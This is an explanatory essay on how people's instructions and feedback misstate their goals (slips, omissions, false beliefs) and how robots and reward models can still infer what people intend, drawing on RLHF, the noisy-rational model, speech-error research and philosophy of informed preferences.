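# How People Misstate Their Goals, and What a Machine Can Still Learn from Them

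## Learning a goal from a person who makes mistakes

A machine that works for people cannot observe their goals directly, so it has to infer them from instructions and from feedback on what it did or offered. It may also observe people at work. Any of this evidence can misrepresent what a person intended. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence study how a machine can recover the goal anyway, and much of the difficulty arises because people make mistakes in regular ways.

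In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, an article for Oxford's computer science department, Tiffany Horter describes a household robot carrying a heavy sack of groceries. Its owner, in a hurry, tells it to "just toss it wherever". The robot throws the sack into the wall and the groceries break. It followed the instruction literally, but the owner hadn't said to keep the groceries intact, which a human helper would have understood without being told. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on failures between people and robots, instructions in ordinary language often omit preconditions, constraints and social considerations, and a robot that takes them literally can act unsafely.

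Omission is one of five human errors on Horter's list:

- Slip: people mix up their words, and ask for the blue mug when they meant the green one.
- False-belief error: they mean exactly what they say but lack knowledge of the world, for instance that the milk has gone off.
- Omission: they leave unsaid something that bears on whether the result will be acceptable.
- Acting against one's values: they do things that are hard to justify by what they themselves value. In the strict sense, a person chooses freely and knowingly what he or she judges to be worse.
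- Overestimated ability: they believe that they can do, foresee or judge more than they can.

In Horter's view, a machine can still learn something about what a person wants from faulty feedback, if it knows what kinds of mistakes people tend to make.

### Instructions, demonstrations and comparisons

People mainly convey goals to machines by describing the result they want, doing the task while the machine observes, or picking the better of two results. The machine can try to work backwards from any of these to a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. This is called reward inference.

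*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and instructions in the same way: the person picks one option from a set, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. The set for a comparison contains the two results shown. The set for a demonstration contains every way the person could have done the task, so a demonstration can rule out more reward functions than a comparison can. The set for an instruction contains the sentences the person could have said, and each sentence stands for all the behaviours that would satisfy it, weighted equally.

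That last reading fails in the grocery example. "Toss it wherever" covers the throw into the wall as well as a soft landing on the sofa, and the owner could have said "put it on the counter" but did not. A robot that reasons this way will conclude that its owner hardly minds how the sack lands. Jeon and colleagues point to the general risk that the machine may assume the wrong set of options behind an instruction or a demonstration, since nobody observes that set, and so infer the wrong reward.

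Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods developers use to train language models to behave as people want, relies on human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed a version for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human shape. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to predict their answers. Meanwhile, the simulated robot practised whatever earned a high score from that network, and the contractors compared new clips of its attempts. The robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

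Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to make OpenAI's GPT-3 better at following written instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The trained models still sometimes answered as if a false premise in an instruction were true. Ouyang and colleagues also stressed that their procedure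 fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. If those people share a misjudgement, the reward model learns it as a preference.

### The noisy-rational model

To get from choices to a reward function, a learner needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, on which people mostly pick the better option and err at random, more often when the options are close. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two options under the person's reward function, then

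P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

The rationality parameter, β, expresses how reliably a person picks the better of two options. If option A is better by 1, a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. People also make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β = 3 and a gap of only 0.1, the better option is chosen just 57% of the time. When β = 1, this model of choice between two options is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard basis for training a reward model according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Jeon and colleagues extend it to any number of options by making the probability of each one proportional to exp(β × its reward). They justify this formula as the one that adds the fewest assumptions when all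 we know is that people's choices are, on average, within a certain margin of the best option. A wider margin means a lower β.

A learner applies the formula in reverse, inferring a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to its owner preferring the green mug by 1 and preferring the blue mug by 1. The owner then asks for the blue mug. The machine should now assign a 73% probability to the owner preferring blue if β is 1, or 95% if β is 3. A machine that treats its owner as infallible sets β to infinity, so a single request for blue permanently rules out every reward function that favours green. If that request was a mistake, the machine has ruled out the correct reward function. With a finite β it can recover, because each later request for green cancels one request for blue.

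One known weakness of the model is that β multiplies the difference in reward, so choices reveal only the product of the two. A careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Another is that the formula implies the error rate approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but a contractor can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted accuracy never exceeds 95%.

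*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a single fixed β treats all human error as uniform noise, whereas cognitive biases arise in particular situations and push people in particular directions. The paper cites earlier evidence that a learner does better when it models these patterns explicitly.

### Random and systematic error

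The objection matters because averaging cancels out random error but not systematic error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as error that varies unpredictably from item to item and shifts the labels in no consistent direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from the target.

If 101 raters compare the same two answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority picks the worse answer only about 2% of the time. With 11 raters it would do so about 25% of the time, and with 1,001 practically never, so more data solves the problem. But suppose the raters share a false belief, such as that a wrong statement in one of the answers is true, and this makes each of them wrong 60% of the time. The majority of 101 is then wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters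 makes a wrong verdict more likely. Checking how often the raters agree would not reveal the problem, because any two of them agree 52% of the time in both cases.

Some questions mislead most people. In the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about an outspoken former philosophy student who is concerned about social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second description, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The second description cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

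Averaging several people's judgements helps on more ordinary questions, up to a point. In the data behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people compared summaries, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the raters had erred independently of each other, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. The raters evidently tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, as one would expect if some comparisons were hard for everyone or if the researchers were sometimes wrong.

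Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging works only if the raters' errors centre on the true preference. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even when the raters err independently of one another. They hypothesise that stress could cause such a shift among raters who work under distressing conditions, and they propose tests for this.

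*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence, from two collections of human ratings, that rating errors can lean in one direction. Removing the raters who contradicted themselves most changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors scattered evenly around the true value would have left the averages roughly where they were. These changes do not prove that the excluded raters were wrong, since they may also have held different views. Some of the movement could also come from guessing, which pulls an average towards the middle of the scale, and adding more guessers would not correct that pull. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging recovers the signal when raters understand the question alike, hold stable views on it and have a fair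 way to express them. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet those conditions.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists were classifying human error decades before RLHF. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) draws its main distinction between mistakes, which people make before or while forming an intention, and slips, which they make in carrying it out. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines roughly 1,000 incidents, including one in which a speaker meant a coin but said "You need a pencil to turn that slot." It excludes bad goals and bad decisions from the classification because a person who acts on a bad decision is still doing what he or she intended.

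In 1990 James Reason, another psychologist, defined slips, lapses and mistakes in terms that the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course teaches to health workers. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. Mistakes are failures of judgement in choosing an objective or the means to it, whether or not the actions then go according to plan. A person can therefore make both kinds of error at once, by failing to carry out a plan that would not have worked anyway.

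Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* has medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who leaves a dose unchanged, not knowing that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted one, has made a mistake. A machine that reads prescriptions should read the physician's 5 as 0.5, because that is what the physician intended. The junior doctor intended the dose on the page, so the machine can help only by going beyond that intention to the purpose of the prescription, which is the patient's recovery.

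Slips, like mistakes, can be systematic. James Reason calls the idea that errors are random a myth. Errors of every kind take recurrent forms, and the same situations lead different people into error. For example, Norman's collection includes someone who put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Putting the lid on the kettle would be a far less likely slip.

Horter's five errors do not divide cleanly into slips and mistakes either. Mixing up one's words is a slip, while false beliefs and overestimated ability lead to mistakes. An omission can be either, since a person may forget something or not think it important. Sometimes an omission is not an error at all, because speakers can reasonably leave out what is obvious to their listeners. Acting against one's values is neither a slip nor a mistake, because the person judges correctly and acts as planned,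 but still does what he or she thinks is worse.

### From values to words

A finer division separates the steps between what a person cares about and what reaches the machine. The person's values determine which outcomes would be good. Their beliefs about the world determine which actions seem likely to lead to those outcomes, and their beliefs about themselves determine which of those actions seem manageable and which results they feel qualified to judge. The person then makes a choice and expresses it in words or, when giving feedback, in a rating or a click. Horter's errors occur at different steps in this process.

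| Link | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | False-belief error | The owner thinks the sack holds only towels and says "toss it", but there are eggs inside |
| Beliefs about oneself | Overestimated ability | The owner sends the robot away and tries to lift a sack that is too heavy |
| Choice | Acting against one's values | The owner judges it better to leave the crisps alone and tells the robot to open them |
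| Words | Slip | The owner says "freezer" and means "fridge" |
| Words | Omission | The owner says "toss it wherever" and does not add that nothing should break |

When one link contains an error, the earlier links can still be sound, and the learner can use them. The person who said "freezer" had made a sensible choice, which the machine can recover. The owner who gave the order to toss the towels described their choice accurately, and it would have been a good one if their belief had been true. Someone who knows about both the belief and the eggs can work out what the owner would have said without that false belief.

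None of the errors on the list is an error in the person's values, because values are the standard for judging the other links in the chain. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this standard always exists. Survey research has long shown that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". A rater who makes up a preference on the spot has not misreported anything, and there may be no settled intention for the machine to recover. The chain therefore suits requests about mugs and groceries better than ratings of political neutrality.

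Real cases often involve several links. The owner of the groceries omitted a condition, but perhaps only because they wrongly believed the robot had enough common sense to supply it. Norman found that an error seldom has a single cause, and his 1980 report uses the example of the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife. Both crews had been on duty for a long time, the weather was getting worse, and the KLM crew worried about exceeding its permitted hours. Air traffic control also told the Pan American crew to leave the runway at the third exit, where the turn was too sharp for the aircraft. The crew asked for clarification several times and then evidently assumed that the controller meant the fourth. The words "third exit" did not show whether the controller had misspoken or did not know how widely a 747 turns.

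## Slips: saying or choosing something other than what one meant

A person who asks for the blue mug while meaning the green one has made a slip. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, cites the linguists Boomer and Laver, who define a slip of the tongue as an involuntary departure from the sounds, grammar or words that the speaker currently intends. The word "currently" separates slips from changes of mind. Someone who asks for the blue mug and then decides on the green one did mean blue the first time. A rater giving feedback makes the equivalent of a slip of the tongue by accidentally clicking the answer they consider worse.

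### How people misspeak

Fromkin and her colleagues collected more than 600 speech errors over three years and, where possible, asked the speakers what they had been thinking of saying. Most of the errors involved single sounds, as when someone said "teep a cape" for "keep a tape". A listener can often spot these because the result is not a word or makes no sense.

Wrong words are harder to spot because the sentence usually stays grammatical. When speakers substitute or swap whole words, nouns nearly always replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. One speaker in Fromkin's collection said "a laboratory in our own computer". The wrong word often sounds like the right one, as in "bottle of page five" for "bottom of page five", or has a related meaning. Some speakers said the opposite of what they meant, like the one who complained that a room was too hot and then corrected "hot" to "cold". A thermostat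 that acted on the first version would have made a cold room colder, and nothing in the sentence would have revealed the error.

Collections like Fromkin's cannot show how often people slip, because collectors miss many errors and cannot always write down the ones they hear. Recordings give a better estimate. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, searched transcripts of conversations between educated British adults, 34 texts of at least 5,000 words each. They found 191 slips, or roughly one in every 900 words. In 50 of these, or about one in every 3,400 words, the speaker replaced one whole word with another, and many of these were pronouns or prepositions. The count is conservative because Garnham and colleagues could not ask the speakers what they had meant and left out anything that might have been a deliberate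 change of plan.

People slip more often in some tasks than in others. In Levelt's *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983), 53 Dutch adults described patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. They named the wrong colour 472 times in 2,809 descriptions, or about once in every six. The error they corrected most often was saying "orange" for pink. Between a third and more than half of the corrected errors replaced a colour with a similar one, depending on how strictly one defines similarity, but similarity of sound had little effect. In 28 of the 187 cases that Levelt could analyse, the wrong colour was the one the speaker was due to mention next, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

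The speakers corrected 218 of the 472 wrong colours, or 46%. They caught 57% of the errors at the end of a phrase but as few as 15% of those that came earlier. Levelt's explanation is that people check their own speech much as they listen to someone else's, by comparing what they hear with what they meant, and that they pay most attention as a phrase ends. A machine therefore learns only a little when a speaker leaves a word uncorrected. If 1% of colour names are wrong and speakers correct 46% of those, then about 0.5% of the uncorrected names are wrong.

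A correction does not always mean that the first words were wrong. Of the 959 corrections and hesitations that Levelt analysed, 399 repaired an error, but 290 only made acceptable words clearer or more precise, as in "a blue spot, a blue disc". Where speakers interrupt themselves helps to distinguish the two. They broke off in the middle of the troublesome word in 23% of the error corrections but only 7% of the refinements.

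### Interpreting words that may be wrong

A listener who suspects a slip has to weigh what the speaker probably wanted against what the speaker said. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational Integration of Noisy Evidence and Prior Semantic Expectations in Sentence Interpretation*, treat speech as a noisy channel, in which a sentence can change between the speaker's intention and the listener's understanding. Among the possible causes, *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) mentions speech errors, background conversation in a café and lapses of attention. The listener's task is then a calculation with Bayes' rule:

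P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning).

The first factor on the right is the probability, before the listener hears the words, that the speaker would want to convey this meaning. The second is the probability that a speaker with this meaning would produce these words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies the two factors for each possible meaning, then scales the products to add up to 1.

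*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) describes evidence that readers sometimes correct a writer's likely slips. Gibson and colleagues had asked people to read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answer questions about who or what received something. Only about half of the answers followed the literal wording. The other readers evidently supplied a missing "to" and understood that the daughter received the candle. With plausible sentences, nearly all answers were literal. Readers also took absurd sentences such as "The ball kicked the girl" literally almost every time. To make sense of that sentence, they would have had to assume that the writer had swapped two nouns or dropped two words, and either mistake is less likely than dropping one word.

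In Bader and Meng's experiments, German readers reinterpreted certain absurd sentences more often when such sentences were rare. This fits the model, since a reader who has met many absurd sentences has reason to think the writer means them. But psychologists disagree about why people depart from the literal meaning. Some think the cause is quick, shallow reading, while others, including Bader and Meng in earlier work, think it is the way people answer the questions afterwards. The formula is still the right one for a machine to use, even if human readers don't use it.

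Consider the mugs again. Suppose that the owner wants either the green or the blue mug, and that people who want one of them name the other 1% of the time. From the owner's habits, the machine puts the probability of green at 90%. The owner then asks for the blue mug. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The owner wants green and has made a slip: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- The owner wants blue and has said so: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099.

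The probability of green is now 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The machine should bring the blue mug, even though it was fairly confident of green a moment earlier. The same calculation with other starting points gives these results:

| Probability of green before the request | Probability of green after "blue" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A machine needs very strong evidence from context to overrule a clear word. If its owner asks for the blue mug, it should bring the green one only when the owner is more likely to have wanted the green mug and misnamed it than to have wanted the blue mug and said so. Habit is seldom strong enough evidence, partly because people have more reason to speak up when they want something unusual. An owner who has drunk from the green mug on 999 mornings out of 1,000 may not bother to mention the mug until the day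 they want the blue one.

The answer also depends on the slip rate. In the British conversations, speakers substituted one word for another about once in 3,400 words. If the owner said "blue" for green that rarely, hearing "blue" would lower even a 99.9% probability of green to 23%. But Levelt's results suggest that a machine should allow for more slips between similar colours than between dissimilar ones, so an overall slip rate is a poor substitute for knowing which words people confuse. If the machine is still unsure, it can ask the speaker.

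In the noisy-rational model, people err less often the more they care about the choice. The mug calculation instead uses a constant slip rate of 1%, whether the owner slightly prefers the green mug or cannot stand the blue one.

### Robots that mishear or receive the wrong word

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar calculation into a robot assistant. The robot transcribes the instruction, and a language model translates the transcript into a task. If the task is possible and the language model gives it a high enough probability, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot infers the person's probable goal from their actions and looks for a task that would help with that goal and also fits the transcript. In one demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal box, but because of background noise the robot transcribed "Can you pass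 the CD box?" With no CD in sight, the robot inferred that the person was making cereal and fetched the cereal box.

The researchers tested the system in a simulated home with 3,080 recordings of instructions. Some had background noise or a foreign accent, and in others the researchers had replaced a random word with a similar-sounding one. The system identified the right task 74% of the time, compared with 64% for a version that used only the transcript, 44% for one that only observed the person's actions, and 80% for human listeners. When the full system chose the wrong task, its choice was still useful about 70% of the time. In a smaller test of breakfast tasks for a real robot, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the transcript alone and 100% for people. The system needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, which is harder to write for a household's whole day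 than for breakfast.

Most of these recordings tested mishearing rather than misspeaking. The formula treats the two alike, because either can put the wrong word in the transcript, but the robot checks the context only when the transcript looks doubtful. If a blue mug is on the table and the owner clearly asks for it, the robot will fetch it without considering what the owner is doing. The mug calculation suggests that this shortcut is usually right. It fails in the rare cases where the context should outweigh a clear word.

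A robot can also wait for the speaker to notice the slip. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot to handle such corrections. In one of their cases, an instructor says "reach the red cube" but means the green one. When the robot approaches the wrong object, the instructor adds a correction such as "No, sorry, I mean the green cube". The robot receives the correction joined to the original instruction, so it has to keep the verb and replace the colour. It learned to do this by trial and error in simple reaching and pushing tasks. Corrections that only ruled something out, such as "not the red one", were slightly harder to learn. With three objects, the robot needed millions of practice steps to learn to push the right one after a correction.

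The instructor in these experiments was a computer program that had the correct object on record and detected every approach to a wrong one. Levelt's speakers missed more than half of their errors in naming colours, although a person who sees a robot reach for the wrong cube has a second chance to notice the mistake.

If the person says nothing, their face may not help much. For *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021) filmed 21 people using Amazon's Alexa and asked online workers to judge from silent clips whether each person had got what they wanted. The workers were right 52.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The errors were Alexa's, but a person who receives the wrong mug because of their own slip might be just as hard to read.

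### Slips in feedback

A rater who clicks on the wrong answer may not notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something close to this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the comparisons, the worker saw one answer, labeled as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, Wu secretly showed the answer they had rejected. The workers objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers let all four pass. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of such swaps.

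Some workers defended the answer they had rejected. One had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer with Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The swapped answer stated that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Wu used language models to match each worker's explanation to one of the two answers and checked the results by hand. Of the 182 explanations from workers who did not object, 69 matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Another 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to assign. Written reasons can therefore show what a worker meant to choose when the recorded choice is wrong, and a learner could look for ratings where the two disagree.

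The workers had clicked on the answer they meant to choose, so the swaps were not slips. Wu's experiment measures how well people notice a wrong record of their choice, not how often they misclick. It suggests that a page asking raters to confirm the selected answer would catch few misclicks, but this may not hold in ordinary rating work. Someone who presses the wrong button may notice at once, and many professional platforms keep both answers on the screen, whereas Wu's page showed only one. Some workers may also have made up their preference on the spot, and so had little to compare the page with.

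Wu then examined how much damage wrong labels do. He randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. He measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. The margin halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, was much less affected. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, and dropped to chance only at 50%.

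The noisy-rational model helps explain the difference. Suppose that raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the recorded comparisons. With β = 1, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The gap nearly halves, but A still has the higher reward. On average, random reversals cannot change the order of two answers until they affect half of the labels.

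With a limited number of comparisons, the order does change for some pairs. Wu's smaller model ranked about 11% of pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels when 10% of labels were wrong, and about 20% when 30% were wrong. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 machine-written answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of wrong labels grew. At 50%, the choices were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's scores for its own choices kept rising as the number of available answers increased.

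Reversals on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of comparisons, nearly as many as when half the labels were reversed at random. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins, the two disagreed on only 23%. This would matter for slips if people make more of them, or catch fewer, when the answers are close. Wu's evidence on that point comes from language models acting as judges, which were more likely to accept a false statement about which answer they had chosen when their original preference was weak.

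The reversals on close pairs were also unlike ordinary slips, because Wu reversed every pair in the group, while accidental clicks would reverse only a few. Wu's smaller model lost little accuracy with 10% of labels reversed, so misclicks should do little damage to a reward model if they are about as rare as slips of the tongue and fall equally on both answers. A slip in a single instruction is more likely to mislead the machine, which may have no other evidence to outweigh it before acting.

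### Hard cases for the definition

Sigmund Freud argued that slips reveal wishes that the speaker has suppressed. If he was right, a machine that corrects "blue" to "green" may be overriding what its owner wants. Research on speech errors offers a simpler explanation for many slips. The speech errors entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes a way to produce them in the laboratory. People silently read word pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", and then have to say "barn door" aloud. Some say "darn bore", because the earlier pairs have prepared them for a *d* followed by a *b*. A suppressed wish seems unlikely to explain this slip, or why Levelt's speakers called a pink dot orange.

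Fromkin did not rule out Freud's explanation. One of her speakers said "I really like to" before correcting it to "hate to get up in the morning". She suggested the speaker had looked for a verb of desire and picked the one with the opposite meaning, either by a random error or because of an unconscious wish. Even so, a slip would be weak evidence of a wish. If a suppressed wish doubled the chance of a particular slip, hearing the slip would only double the odds that the speaker had the wish.

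The malapropism is another hard case. The name comes from Mrs Malaprop in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Psychologists use the term for a slip in which a similar-sounding word replaces the right one. For example, a speaker in the London-Lund recordings said "list of advertisements", apparently meaning "applicants". That speaker presumably knew both words, and would probably correct the error on hearing it played back. Mrs Malaprop would not correct hers, because she says the words she meant to say and is wrong about what they mean. On Boomer and Laver's definition, she has not made a slip.

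The philosopher Donald Davidson took Mrs Malaprop's phrase as the title of a 1986 essay. He observed that listeners easily understand speakers like her by adjusting their view of what the words mean for this speaker on this occasion. He concluded that there is no such thing as a language in the sense many philosophers and linguists had assumed, a fixed set of shared conventions that speakers learn and then apply. Whether or not he is right, a machine should treat her errors differently from slips. After a slip, it should correct the one sentence and expect the speaker to use the word normally next time. It should revise P(words | meaning) for Mrs Malaprop in particular, because her next "epitaphs" will probably mean "epithets" too.

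In Saul Kripke's paper *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. Neither has misspoken or misunderstood a word. The name "Jones" refers to Jones in their language, but the man they are talking about is Smith. Levelt faced the same problem with his coloured dots, since a speaker who called a black dot red might have seen it wrongly. If an owner makes Kripke's mistake and tells a robot to take Jones his coffee, the robot has no slip to correct, because the owner meant to say "Jones" and was mistaken about who was standing there.

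## Missing or false knowledge of the world

A man who wants a gin and tonic points to a bottle and asks for a drink from it. He thinks the bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced a version of this case in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). Finlay (2009) calls that paper one of the most influential and widely discussed in ethics in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*.

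The man has made a false-belief error. He said what he meant, but he would have asked for something else if he had known the bottle held petrol. A speaker who has made a slip will usually correct it when they hear their words repeated, but this man would stand by his request until he smelled the petrol. Missing knowledge can do as much damage as a false belief. Someone who asks for milk in their coffee may never have considered whether the milk has gone off.

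### The means and the end

Williams asked whether the man has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, and answered no. He gave this answer even though the man wants to drink it and, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams thought that all real reasons depend on something that already motivates the person, such as a desire. As Hills retells the case in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, the false belief may explain why the man would drink from the bottle, but it does not give him a reason to.

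The man wants to drink gin, and he wants to drink what is in this bottle as a means to that end. On Williams's account, a wish gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man wants the contents of the bottle only because he falsely believes they are gin. His wish for gin does not depend on that belief, but drinking from this bottle would not satisfy it. A robot that pours him a glass from the bottle therefore gives him the drink he picked out, but not the gin he wanted.

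Whether something is a means or an end depends on which goal one starts from. The man may want gin only because he wants to relax, in which case the gin is itself a means.

### What a person would want if informed

Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, have built a general theory of what is good for a person on cases of this kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

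1. What is good for a person depends on what that person wants, and not on a standard that other people impose.
2. People sometimes want things only because they lack information or believe something false, and getting those things may do them no good.
3. Giving a person the missing information removes this defect and leaves the person's own wants as the standard.
4. So what is good for a person is what he or she would want with full information.

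Brandt's test was whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The added step matters because fully informed people never need information. Someone who knows what is in every bottle has no use for labels, but would want their uninformed self to read them.

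Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable because nobody could be fully informed. A person often has to live a life to know what it is like, and nobody can combine the experience of every life in one mind. Someone who remembers many other ways of living cannot experience Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does, so there may be no informed viewpoint from which to compare that life with the others. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much information and experience would change a person's character and concerns. It is unclear why the changed person's preferences should settle what is good for the original one.

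Railton's extra step partly answers Rosati. The informed version gives advice about the actual person's situation, so a labourer who never studied mathematics need not spend his evenings on theorems just because his informed self would enjoy them. But the adviser is still a changed person, and Rosati doubted that such a person has the right authority. One reply to Sobel is that some lives have no ranking, so a theory that fails to rank them has missed nothing. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* responds to a wider group of objections, which deny that informed preferences exist, that anyone can work out what they are, or that they matter in the way the theory needs.

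The petrol case avoids most of this dispute. The man needs one more fact, and learning it doesn't change who he is or his taste for gin. A machine that tried to work out which career its owner would choose with full information would face both objections.

### How a false belief distorts reward inference

Suppose the man values gin at 2, water at 0 and petrol at −10, and chooses as the noisy-rational model predicts, with a rationality parameter of 1. If he is certain the bottle contains gin, he will choose it over a glass of water 88% of the time. A learner that knows the bottle contains petrol, and assumes the man knows too, will conclude that he values petrol at 2 more than water, when he actually values it at 10 less. Watching him choose 10,000 times would make the learner more confident in this false conclusion, because the error is systematic.

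A better model uses the rewards the person expects in the noisy-rational formula, instead of the actual ones. An option's expected reward is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If the man thinks there is a 10% chance that the bottle contains petrol, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, and he chooses it 69% of the time. A learner with this 10% estimate can use the formula to infer from his choices how much he likes gin.

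The learner does not observe beliefs either, so it cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a man drinks petrol because he likes it or because he thinks it is gin. Common knowledge about people is enough to settle this case, but not to tell whether someone took a longer route because they like the view or because they thought the short one was closed. A learner needs independent evidence about beliefs or goals, or an assumption that links them, as in the model Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use to infer false beliefs and temptation together.

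### Mistaken pictures of how the world works

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. Its method assumes that people who make such mistakes act almost optimally given their own beliefs about the world. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the person expects after taking it. Q depends on the person's goal and on what they think each action leads to.

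In this method, a person first does several tasks whose goals are given to the machine, which records the person's actions. The machine then searches for the beliefs about the world that would make those actions most probable. On a new task, it assumes the person still has those beliefs and infers the goal.

Reddy and colleagues found that learning a person's picture of the world without knowing any of their goals was usually too difficult. In a simulated test, a method that inferred the picture and the goal together did better than chance but much worse than their method, which was given the goals. Knowing the goal may still not be enough if there is only one task. A person who always steers towards the same flag could believe that every action leads to that flag. Adding tasks with other flags rules this out, because the person then steers differently for each. It also helps to assume that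 people expect only results that some available action could actually produce.

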